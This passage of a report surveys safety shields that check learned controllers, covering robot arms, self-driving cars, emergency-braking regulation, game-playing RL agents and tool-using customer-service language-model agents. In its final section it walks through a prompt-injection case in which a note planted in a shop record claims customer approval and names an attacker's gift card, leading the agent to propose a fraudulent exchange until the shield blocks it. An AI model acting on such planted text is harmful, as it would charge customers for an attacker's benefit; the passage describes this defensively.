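Computing time is a smaller problem. The controller has 2 milliseconds for each decision and failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. When that happens, the arm repeats its previous command.

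*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot steered by a human operator. Its shield took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to calculate a correction, but filtering a command and sending it to the robot took up to 22.2 milliseconds, longer than the 20-millisecond control cycle. The shield changed 8.45% of eligible commands in one set-up and 26.78% in another. These rates are a poor guide to normal use, because the operator deliberately moved towards the wrong switch in every trial and the time spent near the limit differed between the set-ups.

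## Self-driving cars: learned driving checked by fixed rules

A robot arm can protect people by stopping, so its shield can allow for any movement they might make. If a car's shield allowed for everything other drivers could physically do, the car would hardly ever move in traffic, and a sudden stop on a busy road is itself dangerous. Shields for cars therefore allow only for movements by other road users within assumed limits, and those limits strongly affect how often the shield intervenes.

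### SafetyNet: a neural network with a rule-based fallback

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues describe a shielded system that drove a real car through downtown San Francisco (*SafetyNet*, 2021). They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet.

A neural network called the planner receives the positions of the car and nearby road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the intended route. It outputs a trajectory, which is a series of future positions and speeds. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of expert human driving. Its training used neither a reward nor the shield, so it could not adapt to the shield.

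The shield, which Vitelli and colleagues call the fallback layer, tests every trajectory in three ways:

- **Physical limits.** The trajectory must stay within bounds on acceleration, curvature and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The bounds come from tests with real vehicles, but the team usually set stricter ones for comfort.
- **Traffic rules.** The car may not run a red light or a stop sign, ignore another vehicle's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
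- **Collisions.** The trajectory must not overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. It must also keep a minimum distance, time to collision and time gap to the vehicle ahead.

If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the fallback layer generates alternatives that follow the lane by holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same tests and chooses the one closest to the planner's proposal:

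executed trajectory = the safe candidate τ_i that minimises ‖τ_planner − τ_i‖

This is action projection onto a short list of manoeuvres.

The collision test uses a forecast of where other road users will probably go, rather than the worst-case prediction used for robot arms. This gives the car more freedom, but the shield can fail when one of them moves in an unlikely way. In one simulated failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

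### Fewer collisions, more hesitation

Vitelli and colleagues first tested the system in simulation, on 80 hours of recorded driving cut into 25-second scenes. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could change speed to avoid a collision. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
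| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |
| Leaving the route | 0 | 0 | – |

A collision here includes passing within 5 cm of an obstacle. The car counts as too passive when it is more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human driver and is behind that driver's position.

The shield made the ride more comfortable as well as safer, partly because it rejects trajectories with too much jerk. But it also made the car slower. For every 1,000 miles, it prevented about 87 collisions and added about 63 passive episodes. Vitelli and colleagues consider this trade-off necessary, though they hope to make the fallback less conservative.

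The comparison probably overstates that cost, because an unshielded car in the simulation could hit something and keep driving without losing time. The planner also had 214 passive episodes without the shield, more than three quarters of the number with it.

As training data increased from 5 hours to 300, the planner's average error in predicting the human driver's position four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 metres to 1.18. Collisions fell only slowly with more data when the planner drove without the shield, but stayed close to zero for every version of the planner with it. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that even an immature planner can drive safely behind the shield. They do not report how often the shield intervened for each version, so it is unclear whether better-trained planners need it less often.

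### In control for 7.9% of the time

On the road, the best planner drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board. It merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

This figure differs from an intervention rate because one long stop adds more to it than several brief corrections. A rough calculation suggests that most of the time in fallback was not spent avoiding imminent crashes. At the simulated rates, the unshielded planner would have had about 14 collisions and 11 close calls in 150 miles. If the car averaged 15 mph, the fallback was in control for about 47 minutes, or nearly two minutes for each of these 25 events, which is longer than most near-misses in a city last. The fallback probably spent the rest of the time enforcing traffic rules and comfort limits, and responding to conflicts that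 might have resolved without it.

Some takeovers corrected mistakes by the planner. The team reviewed failures from the simulation by hand and found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated buses as if they were the size of cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights, which the team traced to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data.

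A company with a driverless fleet could calculate the same share of driving time from its logs. It could also review a sample of takeovers to estimate what share of blocks stopped harmless actions, which is unknown for the San Francisco test.

A later paper, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), gives this kind of architecture a more formal basis. It applies the simplex design from the docking experiments to cars. The main controller regains control only once the car is safe by some margin. The safety condition comes from a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

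### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced RSS at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. A car that follows RSS must be ready for anything other drivers might reasonably do, but not for everything physically possible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a driver who expects the car ahead to brake like an ordinary car, not a racing car.

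For two cars in the same lane, RSS assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably could. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes with at least a certain force until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still avoids a collision:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

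*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, gives example values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), then

d = 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 70 metres

or about 2.3 seconds of driving. As soon as the gap is smaller than this, the car has to brake until it is safe again, as Mobileye's *RSS Explained* puts it in its first rule.

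Most of the 70 metres comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 11 metres. The response time matters less, but an extra tenth of a second adds 4.6 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where such delays are relevant.

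Nobody has settled the right values for the RSS parameters. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, describes them as open to discussion and regulation, so the library lets users change them.

### What enforcing the distance would cost

RSS can affect road capacity. For instance, cars 5 metres long travelling at 108 km/h with gaps of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, would have to widen the gaps or slow down to obey RSS with the example values.

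| Traffic | Speed | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 108 km/h | 45 m | 2,160 |
| Same speed, wider gaps | 108 km/h | 70 m | 1,440 |
| Same gaps, lower speed | 84 km/h | 45 m | 1,690 |

The rule would reduce the lane's capacity by a third in one case and by about a fifth in the other. But if the designer assumes that both cars brake equally hard, the rule requires a gap of only 11 metres. These drivers already leave four times that, so the rule would not reduce capacity at all. In light traffic, even the stricter version would have little effect because there is room for wider gaps.

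At junctions without traffic lights, a car has to act without knowing what the other drivers intend. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) calls RSS conservative for this reason. It proposes using right of way to decide the order in which cars pass, and compares the two approaches on average delay and throughput in simulation.

### How often human drivers break the rule

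Recordings of human traffic show how often a following-distance shield would step in if the agent drove like a person. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, used video-based tracking data for more than 8,500 vehicles on a US boulevard and a US highway, all from two mornings in June 2005. Their formula is simpler than the RSS one because it assumes that both vehicles brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear vehicle keeps its speed until it brakes:

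safe distance = (v_r² − v_f²) ÷ (2 · 8) + v_r · δ

where δ is the reaction time. They used 2 seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for an automated car. The table shows how often the actual gap was too small, leaving out gaps of more than five times the safe distance.

| Situation | Reaction time | Boulevard | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 2 s | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| Following another vehicle | 0.3 s | 3.3% | 1.1% |
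| Just after a vehicle cuts in | 2 s | 48.3% | 78.6% |
| Just after a vehicle cuts in | 0.3 s | 10.6% | 14.1% |

Althoff and Lösch conclude that an automated car can fit into normal traffic and still keep a safe distance, because its quick reactions let it follow as closely as people do. Changing the reaction time to 0.2 or 0.4 seconds made little difference.

The conclusion depends more on the assumption about braking, which they did not vary in the same way. At 108 km/h, their formula requires an automated car to stay 9 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed, whereas RSS with the example values requires 70 metres. Above roughly 90 km/h, RSS with those values requires a longer gap than the two-second rule, which drivers broke more than half of the time. If the agent drove like the people in the recordings, an RSS shield with these values would therefore intervene far more often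 than 1% to 3% of the time.

Other studies of recorded traffic also report different results. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues) found that RSS violations were infrequent with the chosen traffic data and RSS values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) used the RSS distance to find dangerous moments in highway recordings. Some recordings began with vehicles already too close together, so the study had to require that each scenario start safely.

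*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers depart from a safety-distance rule, using 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public driving data. Just over half of the drivers obeyed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. This suggests that many of a shield's corrections would be small if it can respond gently.

Whether such corrections are unnecessary depends on what counts as harmless. Following too closely almost always ends without a crash, because the car in front seldom brakes at full force. If driving counts as harmless whenever it doesn't lead to a crash, nearly all of a following-distance shield's interventions would be mistakes. Under RSS they would be correct, because the driver could not have avoided a crash if the car in front had braked hard. A harmless-block rate for this kind of shield means little unless the experimenters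 say which definition they used.

### Cut-ins and lane changes

Critics of large safety gaps argue that other drivers will keep cutting into them, and that the automated car will have to slow down each time to restore its distance. Althoff and Lösch found that many drivers cut in even when the gap was too small by human standards, so a shorter gap would not reliably keep them out.

Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, 11% to 14% of cut-ins left too little distance to the car behind. A shield would have to intervene in about one in eight cut-ins, however well its agent drove. Training can reduce these interventions only if the agent learns to anticipate cut-ins and make room early.

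Shields for an agent's own lane changes also have to predict other drivers. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the shield a model of how people decide to change lanes, including the regret they expect to feel about a bad choice. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a shield during and after training. It also lets the agent abandon a lane change halfway and return to its original lane, so the agent can correct a bad decision before the shield has to.

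A shield can also slow other drivers. *SafetyNet* measures the time its own car loses, but a car that hesitates also delays everyone behind it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) addresses part of this problem at junctions. Its agent learns to disturb traffic as little as possible, measured by how much other vehicles have to brake, while the system uses predictions of their movements to rule out unsafe actions.

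### Automatic emergency braking: a shield for human drivers

Automatic emergency braking, the most widespread shield on the road, acts mostly on human drivers. It applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. The US road safety agency NHTSA reports in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) that the system is standard on almost all new light vehicles. Its record shows the problems that false interventions cause when a shield is widely used, but provides little evidence of how a learned driving policy would adapt to a shield.

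These systems intervene very late. In *Vision Zero* (2018), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua explain that the systems usually wait until the time to collision, the distance divided by the difference in speed, is between one and two seconds. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold does nothing until the cars are 2 centimetres apart. Under RSS, the rear car would have to brake much earlier, because the front car might brake at any moment.

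The delay limits false alarms. Braking hard for a nonexistent obstacle frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end crash, so manufacturers accept that the system will miss some real dangers. Even so, *Vision Zero* cites a study by a US insurance institute in which cars with emergency braking and collision warnings had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye propose a system that brakes earlier but increases the force gradually. A false alarm would then do less harm, so the designer could accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. The SARA shield for robot arms also relies on a gentler response. Mobileye, which sells such technology, estimates that the system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this has not been measured on the road.

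### How the US standard tests for false braking

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires these systems to work at up to 145 km/h. In tests, a car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. Manufacturers may not provide a switch that turns the system off, with exceptions for police cars and towing. A driver could switch off Mobileye's proposed system.

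The standard includes two tests for braking without cause, both at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes during roadworks.
- The car drives between two stationary vehicles whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart.

The tester runs each test with and without pressing the brake. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h, so a brief, gentle false activation still passes.

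These tests check for two familiar causes of false braking, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary driving. A system could pass both and still brake for a shadow or an overhead sign every few thousand miles. The base-rate problem applies here too, because dangerous situations are rare. Estimating the rate of false activations requires records from cars in daily use.

Stricter requirements may make false braking worse. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h but 31 metres from 80 km/h, so at higher speeds the system has to decide while the obstacle is further away and harder to identify. Boigon (2024) reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* that carmakers predicted more false braking under the new standard. NHTSA was already investigating false activations at the time, and in November 2026 it was still asking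 the public and the industry for data on false braking and its dangers.

NHTSA also proposed on 24 November to postpone the automatic emergency braking standard by two years, from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers. According to NHTSA, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems do not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

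The main carmakers' association had already challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts the change.

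## Pac-Man and Snake: shields in game environments

Shields for cars rely on fixed assumptions about how hard other drivers might brake. In a simple computer game, a designer can watch the opponents long enough to estimate how likely each of their moves is. A probabilistic shield uses these estimates to permit small risks and block large ones.

### Two ways to set the threshold

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built such a shield for Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*). They first counted how often ghosts made each move in small mazes, given Pac-Man's approximate position, and turned the counts into probabilities. For example, if a ghost turned left in 30 of 40 similar situations, they would give it a 75% probability of turning left.

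Software uses this model to calculate v(a) for each move a at a junction, the lowest probability of capture within the next ten steps that Pac-Man can achieve after making that move. The dots don't affect the danger, so the calculation ignores them, which cuts the number of possible game states for the classic maze from about 10^50 to 10^12.

The shield can apply either an absolute or a relative threshold:

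absolute: allow move a if v(a) ≤ λ

relative: allow move a if δ · v(a) ≤ v(safest move)

A higher δ makes the relative shield stricter. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest move, and at δ = 0 it allows every move. The next table applies λ = 10% and δ = 0.5 to invented risks at one junction at three moments.

| Moment | Left | Up | Right | Absolute shield allows | Relative shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
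| Ghosts at a distance | 2% | 5% | 20% | Left, up | Left |
| Ghosts closing in | 15% | 25% | 60% | None, so left as a fallback | Left, up |
| One safe exit | 0% | 1% | 20% | Left, up | Left |

The relative shield allows moves with up to twice the lowest risk. It therefore allows some dangerous moves when every move is dangerous, but if one move carries no risk, it blocks every move that does. An absolute shield may block every move, so it needs a fallback, such as allowing only the safest one.

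Both thresholds apply to one decision at a time, so risk can build up. If Pac-Man took a 5% risk at each of 20 junctions, a ghost would catch it in 64% of games. The calculation of v(a) also assumes the safest possible play afterwards, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can be far more dangerous.

### Higher scores in Pac-Man, mostly from survival

Jansen and colleagues used the relative threshold. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. It gained 500 points for collecting every dot and lost 500 if it was caught, and either event restarted the game. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

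| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the smallest maze, the end-of-game bonus or penalty averaged 340 points with the shield and −460 without it. This accounts for 800 points of the 895-point difference between the two agents. As with the satellites, most of the gain came from survival. In the largest maze, neither agent won, but the shielded agent earned about 840 points before capture and the unshielded agent earned 371.

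The unshielded agent is a weak baseline that lost at least 96% of its games. It chose its moves using only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. Against three or four ghosts, the shield's ten-step look-ahead was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

In a second task, with forklifts in a warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. Shielding eight of them raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more had little further effect. A designer can therefore save computing time by shielding only the most dangerous places.

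### Weakening the shield when progress stalls

A cautious shield can leave Pac-Man circling in a safe corner while dots remain elsewhere. Jansen and colleagues address this by lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. Changing δ requires no new calculation because the shield stores the risk of every move.

In the first row of the junction example, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the highest permitted risk from 4% to 5%, which allows Pac-Man to go up. In the third row, the safest move has no risk, so lowering δ would not permit any riskier move unless δ reached zero. Jansen and colleagues weakened the shield this way in their experiments but report no scores without the weakening, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

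### Snake: computing the shield during play

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that avoids hours of preparation by calculating risks during play. In the paper's two-player version of Snake, a snake wins by eating all its apples before its rival does, or by making the rival crash into it. Each snake chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can calculate the risks at the next crossing while the snake is in a corridor.

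A shield's calculation time grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. In 200 calculations, looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second, while looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can wait for a late answer.

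The first of the three trained agents, a simple learner, earned high rewards from the start with a shield that looked 15 steps ahead. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while its unshielded counterpart won 54.

The other two agents used neural networks. One earned reward mainly for apples and kept away from its rival, and the other learned to cut its rival off. Könighofer and colleagues trained each agent in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that blocked moves with more than a 1% risk, with an "informed" shield at the same 1% threshold, and with an informed shield at a 50% threshold. An informed shield subtracts 100 points for every option it blocks, even if the agent would not have chosen it.

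During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones. The apple-eating snake did slightly worse with the 1% shields than with the 50% shield, because the 1% shields kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which could let its rival finish first.

After training, the attacking snake played 1,000 games with a 1% shield and 1,000 without one.

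| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| 1% shield | 906 | 698 |
| Informed 1% shield | 919 | 776 |
| Informed 50% shield | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the differences between the four agents could be due to chance. None of them lost through a collision, so their remaining losses came from the rival finishing its apples first. In the car-following experiment, agents had to train with the shield to do well under it, but here adding it after training worked just as well. The unshielded snake had probably learned most of what the shield enforces, since the shield added only 43 wins.

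With the shield off, the snake that had trained without one did best. The others had come to rely on the shield, as had the robots in *CBF-RL* that trained with only a shield.

Telling the agent about blocked moves recovered 78 of the 172 wins lost in training with the 1% shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the penalty is hard to learn from because it applies to a move that might lead to a crash several steps later rather than to the crash itself. It may also be hard to learn from because, like the constant penalty in the projection example, it is the same for a slightly risky move as for a disastrous one.

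Neither the Pac-Man nor the Snake study reports how often the shield blocked a move or how many blocked moves were harmless. With a 1% risk threshold, many probably were. For example, the shield would block a move with a 2% risk of collision, even though the snake would avoid a collision 98 times out of 100 if it played carefully afterwards.

### Hidden positions and rare rewards

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues studied agents that can't see exactly where they are. Their shield tracks every position the agent could be in and allows only moves that are safe from all of them. The designer has to supply a map of which moves can lead where, but not the probability of each outcome.

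The shield helped a lot in Obstacle, a small maze with hidden traps. The agent starts in an uncertain place, moves an uncertain distance, and gets a large reward only at the exit. An agent moving at random fell into a trap after about 12 steps without the shield, but survived to reach the exit with it, after about 47 steps on average. The learning agent therefore found the reward much sooner and learned faster.

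In Evade, an agent has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. The shield made almost no difference to the trained agent. It often blocked no moves, and when it did block one, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. The blocked moves also carried little risk, so the unshielded agent was rarely caught because of them.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent which moves the shield would allow could replace the shield itself. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received this list as an extra input did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations.

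A shield can keep an agent from finishing a task in time, as Carr and colleagues found with a rover that has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The rover's movements are partly random, and the shield sends it back to recharge before it can go too far, so it may need several attempts. When runs were limited to 13 steps, the shielded rover never arrived, while an unshielded one often did by risking an empty tank. The shielded rover's disadvantage faded with longer runs.

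### Why this shield could be switched off

Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training games, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a falling probability. The table gives the number of games with a safety violation, averaged over six tasks.

| Shield in training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
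| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The shield had kept the agent alive long enough to find the rare reward, and the agent could then repeat a successful route. Fading the shield out also let the agent occasionally experience the penalty for an unsafe move, while the shield still blocked most other unsafe moves.

The Snake agents had no such transition because Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield only for tests, so the agents could not learn from the resulting crashes. Their unshielded snake also learned the game well, whereas many of Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents struggled to find the goal. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see everything, even unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks.

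### The computing cost of learning a shield

All these shields need a model before training starts. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) instead build the model during training, from the agent's own experience. Their software treats two situations as the same if similar events followed them, and regularly recomputes the shield. The shield can therefore block a mistake the agent has not yet made, provided the agent has made a similar one.

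The table shows total running time and the average reward of the best agent from each run, averaged over 30 runs.

| Task | Time, no shield | Time, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 31 min | 101 min | 918.9 | 921.8 |
| Grid with another robot | 3 min | 76 min | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | 6 min | 14 min | −69.1 | −65.9 |
| Taxi | 6 min | 10 min | −147.6 | −92.9 |
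| Simple self-driving car | 14 min | 168 min | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Pavement robot | 13 min | 107 min | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | 128 min | 209 min | 375.5 | 622.1 |

Shields can add computing time as well as reduce reward. With a shield, the racing agent took 81 minutes longer to train but scored far higher, and it spun off the road in about 77% fewer training runs. The extra time depended little on how slow the simulation was, so it was a modest addition for car racing but made the small grid task take 26 times as long.

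In the grid and pavement tasks, the shield increased the time taken and reduced the reward. Waga and colleagues think it treated some useful moves as dangerous because they resembled earlier failures. They also had to remove most of the randomness from their tasks, because the method assumes that the same actions by the agent and its surroundings always have the same result.

### Newer results from 2025 and 2026

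Recent studies only partly support the early finding that shields speed up learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), again uses Pac-Man with one ghost and limits the risk of capture over the whole game to 1%. The shield tracks how much of this allowance is left. If a move leads to two positions with equal probability, the agent could allow a 0.5% risk from one and a 1.5% risk from the other, because the average is still 1%.

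The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training but learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It learned much more slowly in a task where the safe way past a lava field was a long detour. Both agents used PPO, a stronger learning method than the one in the first Pac-Man study, so the unshielded agent probably needed protection less.

The results in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are closer to the early ones. In a grid world with lava, shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% reached high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

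The benefit may also depend on how much data the agent has. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that learn from a fixed set of past records. The shield improved average performance most when records were scarce. With larger sets, agents did equally well with or without it.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse results get when the shield's model is imprecise. The shield starts with the set of possible outcomes and estimates their probabilities during training. In one task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the results after training, averaged over 100 repetitions.

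| Shield | Steps ahead | Reward | Runs ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| Learned probabilities | 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| Learned probabilities | 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Exact probabilities | 100 | 19.9 | 4.5% |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer but lowered its reward. With a 100-step look-ahead, the learned shield reduced reward by about 22 points and the exact one by about 10, with similar failure rates. Roughly half of the learned shield's reward loss therefore came from imprecise probabilities rather than from the safety rule.

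A short look-ahead can also miss a danger. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or less, it took the risky road and failed in 40% of runs. At 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1.

These newer studies still use small games and grid worlds, so they are weak evidence of how much a shield would hinder an agent in a more complex game, where the designer may not be able to list the possible outcomes of each move.

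### Why games are a favourable case

In a game, the shield has exact positions, a short list of moves and fixed rules. Jansen and colleagues still had to estimate how the ghosts behave, but they could observe as many games as they needed. Outside a game, the designer may have less data and noisier measurements, and the gravity-well results suggest that a shield can reduce an agent's performance much more when its model is imprecise.

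Resets help the agent more than the shield does. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the agent loses 500 points and starts again, so even an unshielded agent can learn from thousands of failures. This makes the shield look less valuable than it would be on a machine that a single failure could destroy.

Brorholt and colleagues designed their method for situations in which failures during training matter, but the agent still takes risks to collect data. In 5% of training steps, it picks a move at random from all those available, including moves the shield would block. Without this exception, a shield built from little data may block safe moves because the agent has never tried them. In a game, these random moves can only lose points, but on a real machine any of them could cause damage.

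## Customer-service agents: tool calls checked against written rules

A customer-service agent takes its rules from a company handbook, and many of those rules depend on what the customer has said. A program can check a booking's date against a 24-hour cancellation limit, but checking that the agent asked for confirmation first also requires a record of the conversation. The shield's designer has to turn the handbook's rules into checks that a program can run.

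The agent is a language model connected to tools. At each turn it reads the conversation, the company's rules and a list of tools, then writes either a message to the customer or a tool call. A surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. Some calls only read data, such as an order's status. Others, called writes, change something, such as by issuing a refund.

None of the studies below retrains the agent on the tool calls its shield blocked. The agent can respond to a denial within a conversation, but it starts the next one unchanged. In these studies, the performance lost to the shield can therefore shrink only if the agent recovers better from each denial.

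### Simulated customers and a real rulebook

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which simulates an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions for each task. In the phone-company tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. Scores depend mostly on the final state of the records, so a polite conversation that ends with the wrong refund counts as a failure.

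Barres and colleagues had people review conversations and found that the simulated customer also made errors, which made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. *τ³-Bench*, a later version from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the tasks themselves.

### One exchange, step by step

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a shield that checks every tool call against formal rules. They illustrate it with a customer who wants to exchange an item:

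1. **Proposal.** The agent reads a record in which an attacker has planted a note. The note claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and names the attacker's gift card for the price difference. The agent proposes an exchange that charges this card.
2. **Evidence.** LeanGuard intercepts the call and takes a snapshot of the shop's database. It also consults its own log of earlier events. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the note cannot prove approval.
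3. **Rule check.** The order must belong to the customer, the card must be on the customer's account, and the customer must have confirmed this exact exchange. The last two conditions fail.
4. **Denial.** LeanGuard blocks the call and returns the broken rules with a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.
5. **Correction.** The agent asks, the customer confirms on a separate trusted screen, and the agent sends a new call, which LeanGuard allows. The confirmation covers only that action and works only once.

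The decision follows a fixed formula:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no error occurred

Because of the last condition, LeanGuard blocks a call if the data it needs are missing. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that the program allows a call only when the formal rules permit it. The proof does not show that the formal rules match the company's handbook. A language model drafted the 45 rules for the three businesses, and people corrected them.

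### Task success with and without LeanGuard

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models under three conditions: no shield, a shield that reports only that the call did not run, and a shield that also explains which rule it broke. Each model attempted 278 tasks once per condition. The model names include the number of parameters (adjustable values in the network) in billions.

| Model | No shield | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
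|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

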